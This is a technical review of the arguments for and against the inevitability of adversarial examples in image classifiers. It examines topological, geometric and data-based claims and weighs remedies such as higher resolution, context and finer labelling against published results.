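The argument starts from topology. If the space of images is connected (in one piece) and a classifier uses two labels, then some images with one label lie arbitrarily close to images with the other. The body of the paper uses "compact" instead of "connected", which makes the statement false. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1 together with those from 2 to 3 form a compact set, but a classifier can label the first interval "cat" and the second "dog", and then every "cat" is at least 1 away from every "dog". The proof in the appendix uses connectedness and is correct.

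A photograph of a cat can be turned into one of a dog in at most 255 steps by moving every pixel value towards the dog's by up to 1/255 at a time. Any classifier that labels both photographs correctly, including a person, must change its answer at some step, and the images before and after that step differ by at most 1/255 in every value.

Those two images may look like a double exposure of a cat and a dog, for which either answer is reasonable. Turnbull and Čevora accept that a boundary does no harm if few images lie near it. The question is whether the boundary can be kept away from real photographs.

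Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images with different labels are. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances they found, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures:

| Dataset | Attack budget | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
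| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every attack budget, meaning the farthest an attacker may move an image, is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes, so a robust classifier may be possible. Suppose that every possible cat picture is at least 2r from every possible dog picture, and that a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest such picture. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, the result is still within r of a cat picture and more than r from every dog picture, so the label stays the same.

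The measurement sets a weak requirement, because an L∞ distance of 0.212 requires only one of 3,072 values to differ by that much. The rule also depends on the distance to every possible cat picture, not just to those in the training set, since a new cat may be far from every training dog and still farther from every training cat. Yang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a robust classifier exists for these datasets, but their proof does not show how to learn one from a limited sample.

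### Symmetry and resolution

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted, rotated or flipped. Turnbull and Čevora reason that every such copy must get the same label, so a dog picture has more cat pictures that might lie close to it. This can happen, as in the one-dot example of Singla and colleagues, where requiring the same label at every position reduced the largest possible margin.

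They then argue that high resolution makes the problem rare. They take an image whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely within one class. (They call this image "ε-close" to the boundary, although it is at least ε away.) The number of symmetric copies grows at most as the square of the number of pixels, while the volume of a ball shrinks much faster as dimensions are added. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has at most a few billion copies, and a ball of radius 1 fills about 10^−297,000 of the space of images, so the balls around all the copies together fill almost none of it.

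But this calculation covers the balls around copies of one image, whereas a boundary contains infinitely many points. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge this and reply that the total volume cannot exceed 1. That doesn't help, because the total can approach 1 while each ball's share approaches zero.

A simple classifier shows that it can. Let every pixel value run from 0 to 1, so that the images fill a cube with one dimension per value, and label an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Shifts, rotations and flips leave the average unchanged, so the classifier respects all the symmetries. With k values, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary is

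|sum of (value − 0.5)| / √k

For a random image, each value has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the sum has one of 0.289 × √k. Dividing by √k leaves 0.289, whatever the resolution. A distance of 1 is 3.46 standard deviations, and about 99.95% of random images lie closer to the boundary than that:

| Colour image | Typical distance between two random images | Within 1 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
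| 32 × 32 | 23 | 99.95% |
| 224 × 224 | 158 | 99.95% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 724 | 99.95% |

As resolution increases, points get closer to the boundary relative to the distance between images. At 224 × 224, an attacker can flip the classification of almost any random image by changing each pixel value by less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

The same example is also evidence against the claim that data with more symmetries, such as graphs, must be less stable. Average brightness stays the same however the pixel values are reordered. These reorderings are a far larger set of symmetries than shifts and rotations, yet the share near the boundary is still 99.95%.

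### Random images are not photographs

A random point in the cube looks like television static, which nobody needs to classify. An argument about photographs has to account for how they are distributed in the cube.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do this for any classifier and any set of classes. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. For a random image of the class, the chance that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within an L2 distance ε is at least

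1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(Some of the paper's equations have 2π in the exponent, but the inequality they are based on gives π.) The proof uses isoperimetric inequalities, which give a minimum size for the region around a set. If a set fills half of a high-dimensional cube, nearly all the rest of the cube is within a short distance of it.

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and the chance at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. The guarantee weakens quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. Suppose that the values of a 32 × 32 colour image vary independently and evenly within part of the range from 0 to 1:

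| Part of the range that each value uses | U | Smallest ε with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 0.15 |
| 99% | about 10 to the power 13 | 3.0 |
| 50% | about 10 to the power 925 | 26 |

Leaving out 1% of the range removes the guarantee at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also resemble each other, which concentrates the images much further. The theorem is correct, but it probably does not apply to photographs at common budgets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) lists several other proofs of inevitability based on the same kind of geometry, and each raises the same question of whether it applies to photographs at those budgets.

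Conversely, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier resists attack on most images, at least one class must have most of its images in an exponentially small part of the space. This is because robust images must lie away from the edge of their class's region, and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its edge. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

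Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region and these regions are well separated. Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same region. People can recognise faintly altered pictures, which suggests that photographs meet both conditions.

Shafahi and colleagues also studied the effect of resolution by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that this multiplies the smallest L2 change that defeats every classifier by exactly b. A classifier for small digits can handle the enlarged ones by averaging each block, which divides the L2 norm of any change by at least b. The image's L2 norm also grows by a factor of b, so enlarging it makes the task neither easier nor harder.

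In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, networks with standard training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling. The standard networks' weakness on enlarged digits therefore comes from their training, not from a limit on all classifiers. The content of the images mattered more than their size, since networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. The researchers call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

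### What labels and photographs leave out

Turnbull and Čevora describe a picture that contains both a cat and a dog. One classifier labels it "cat" and the other labels it "dog". If the dataset allows only one label, one of the classifiers counts as wrong. Such a picture may well lie near a decision boundary, where a slight change to the picture can change the label a classifier gives it.

This would explain fragility on ambiguous pictures, but attacks on standard networks succeed on nearly all pictures, including those of a single object without any background. On MNIST, where each image contains one digit, the accuracy of a small standard network that Yang and colleagues trained fell from 99.20% to 59.83% under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1. Turnbull and Čevora's own paper opens with a picture of a pig that is misclassified as an airliner, although the picture contains no airliner.

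Incomplete labels could also contribute to fragility by making a network memorise them. In Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, the network became fragile when it memorised wrong labels. Similarly, when an image shows two animals and the label names only one, a network may have to memorise which one the annotator chose. Nobody has measured how much of the fragility on ordinary datasets comes from this.

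They also point out that a picture is not the thing it shows, and illustrate this with Magritte's painting of a pipe. A photograph loses depth and often scale, so an ear and a wing can look alike, and a traffic light and a picture of one can look the same on camera. People make the same mistakes, for instance by confusing close-ups of dogs with muffins or fried chicken.

These are real limits on what anyone can infer from a photograph, but they apply equally before and after an attack. Changing each pixel value by one step hardly affects which scenes could have produced the picture. If the missing information made "pig" uncertain, the classifier should have had low confidence on the original photograph too, and adding a faint overlay would not justify high confidence in "airliner".

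### Whether accuracy requires fragile features

The claim that systems must use "ever more fragile and esoteric features" to outperform people has the best support of the four claims. Tsipras and colleagues proved a version of it for their model, which has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak measurements that an attacker can reverse.

Suppose that a classifier in this model is 99% accurate. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of images, and the classifier can afford errors on only 1%, so on at least four fifths of that 5% it must follow the weak measurements against the strong feature. Now an attacker reverses the weak measurements on the other 95% of images. To the classifier, these look just like the images where the strong feature was wrong, so it again follows the weak measurements at least four fifths of the time. It is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or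 19% of all images. The same reasoning gives a limit for any accuracy:

| Accuracy without an attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

More training data cannot improve these figures, because the limit comes from the data source. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that some networks may beat people on benchmarks by using brittle features that people ignore.

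*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the size of the L∞ change needed to fool a network roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Telling similar dog breeds apart may require sensitivity to small changes. But the networks also differed in design, so the trend does not prove that accuracy caused the fragility.

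Yang and colleagues object that the model differs from real datasets in the respect that matters. Its classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is as large as the gap between their averages, while in the four datasets the budget is well below half the smallest distance between classes. They also improved both accuracy and robustness on MNIST. With standard training, a larger network scored 99.51% without an attack and 86.01% with one. The same network scored 99.59% and 98.73% after training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image. The attack had only ten steps and a budget of 0.1, so the 98.73% may be somewhat too high, but accuracy and robustness clearly do not conflict on this task.

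On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in the main comparison, trained with TRADES, scored 84.46% without an attack and 48.58% with one. Much of the difficulty was in generalising robustness to new images. An adversarially trained network resisted the attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 43.51% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

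Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how a robust classifier can exist but be infeasible to learn. Their artificial data has many strong features, each +1 or −1, and one faint feature whose sign always equals the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the strong features, like a long table filled in by coin tosses. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy immediately by using the faint feature, but a robust classifier has to learn the table entry by entry.

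For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses 22 strong features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these. A robust classifier trained on this set can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy under attack, averaged over the possible tables, is at most 50.6%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

Real images are less extreme, since similar pictures usually share a label. But Prach and Lampert found that classifiers could reach good ordinary accuracy using only directions that contain a tiny part of CIFAR-10's variance, and that more training data reliably improved robustness. This is consistent with the heavy use of synthetic images in training the best CIFAR-10 networks. Fragile features seem to be an easier way to achieve accuracy, and in some tasks perhaps the only way, but there is no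 proof that classifying photographs is one of those tasks.

### When networks use only part of the evidence

A network can also be fragile because it ignores most of the evidence that separates the classes. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare networks with the best possible classifier on artificial data. They take d random points in d dimensions, drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and give each point its own label.

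Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change shorter than about half that distance, or about 39 for d = 3,072. The network in the theorem must output 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label at each point. A typical change of length 2 fools this network, however large d is.

The proof treats the network as a linear function. For the "cat" output to be 0 at the other 3,071 points, its weights must be at right angles to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction for the weights. The cat point's vector has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is only about 1. An attacker who erases this component removes everything the network uses to recognise the cat. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, and suggest that many fragile features are compressed parts of robust ones.

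So a network can be about √d times less robust than the best classifier, but it need not be. The nearest-point rule is itself a one-layer network. It gives each label i, with point xᵢ, the score

xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2

and picks the highest. The fragility in the theorem comes from forcing every wrong label to score exactly 0, which classification does not require.

There is little evidence from real photographs. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network on four pictures of springer spaniels, and the attacks were only 6% to 7% as long as half the distance to the nearest picture of an Afghan hound. That half-distance is a generous estimate of the longest attack the best classifier could withstand, because the midpoint is a blend of two pictures and the true boundary may be closer.

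Training can push networks towards fragile features even when robust ones exist. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data in k separate clusters, where each label covers several clusters, as "cat" might cover tabbies and Siamese. They prove that under their assumptions a two-layer network learns an average of the clusters in each class instead of detecting them separately. An attack along this average can then succeed with a length of about √(d/k), where d is the number of input dimensions, although a network of the same kind could withstand attacks of length about √d. With 100 clusters, the trained network is therefore about ten times less robust than it could be. Giving every cluster its own label during training restores the lost robustness.

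### The proposed remedies

Turnbull and Čevora recommend higher resolution, more context, exhaustive labelling and limited access to the classifier. They test none of these.

The case for higher resolution depends on the volume argument, which fails. Enlarging digits left the fundamental limit unchanged and made networks with standard training easier to fool. Under an L∞ attack, extra pixels can also give a classifier more faint signals to sum, which an attacker can then reverse. Unlike enlarged digits, sharper photographs may contain new robust detail, so higher resolution might still help some classifiers, but it would take an experiment to find out.

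Context helps most when it comes from a source the attacker can't alter. If a camera's known location makes a pig 10,000 times as likely as an airliner, a classifier that takes this into account adds 9.2 to the pig's lead in score. The attacker has to overcome this larger lead, though a strong attack may still succeed. The surroundings in the photograph offer much less protection, because the attacker can change those pixels too and the surroundings can act as spurious features.

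Exhaustive labelling would remove the contradiction in the picture of a cat and a dog, because the classifier could assign both labels. But each label has its own boundary, and an attacker can search for a faint change that makes the classifier drop the label "pig". The evidence is stronger for finer labels than for longer lists of objects. Besides their proof, Li and colleagues report that labels for the separate clusters improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with standard training. The result is promising, but finer labelling requires knowing which categories matter and paying to label them.

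Limiting access is the most practical of the four options, but it leaves the classifier as fragile as before. Capping queries hinders an attacker who has to find a harmful change by trial and error, but it does little against one who trains a substitute network on similar data and develops the attack on that. In Nakkiran's experiments, more than half of ordinary PGD examples transferred to a newly trained network without any queries to it. A cap also doesn't prevent errors that occur without an attacker, such as a label that changes when the camera moves by one pixel.
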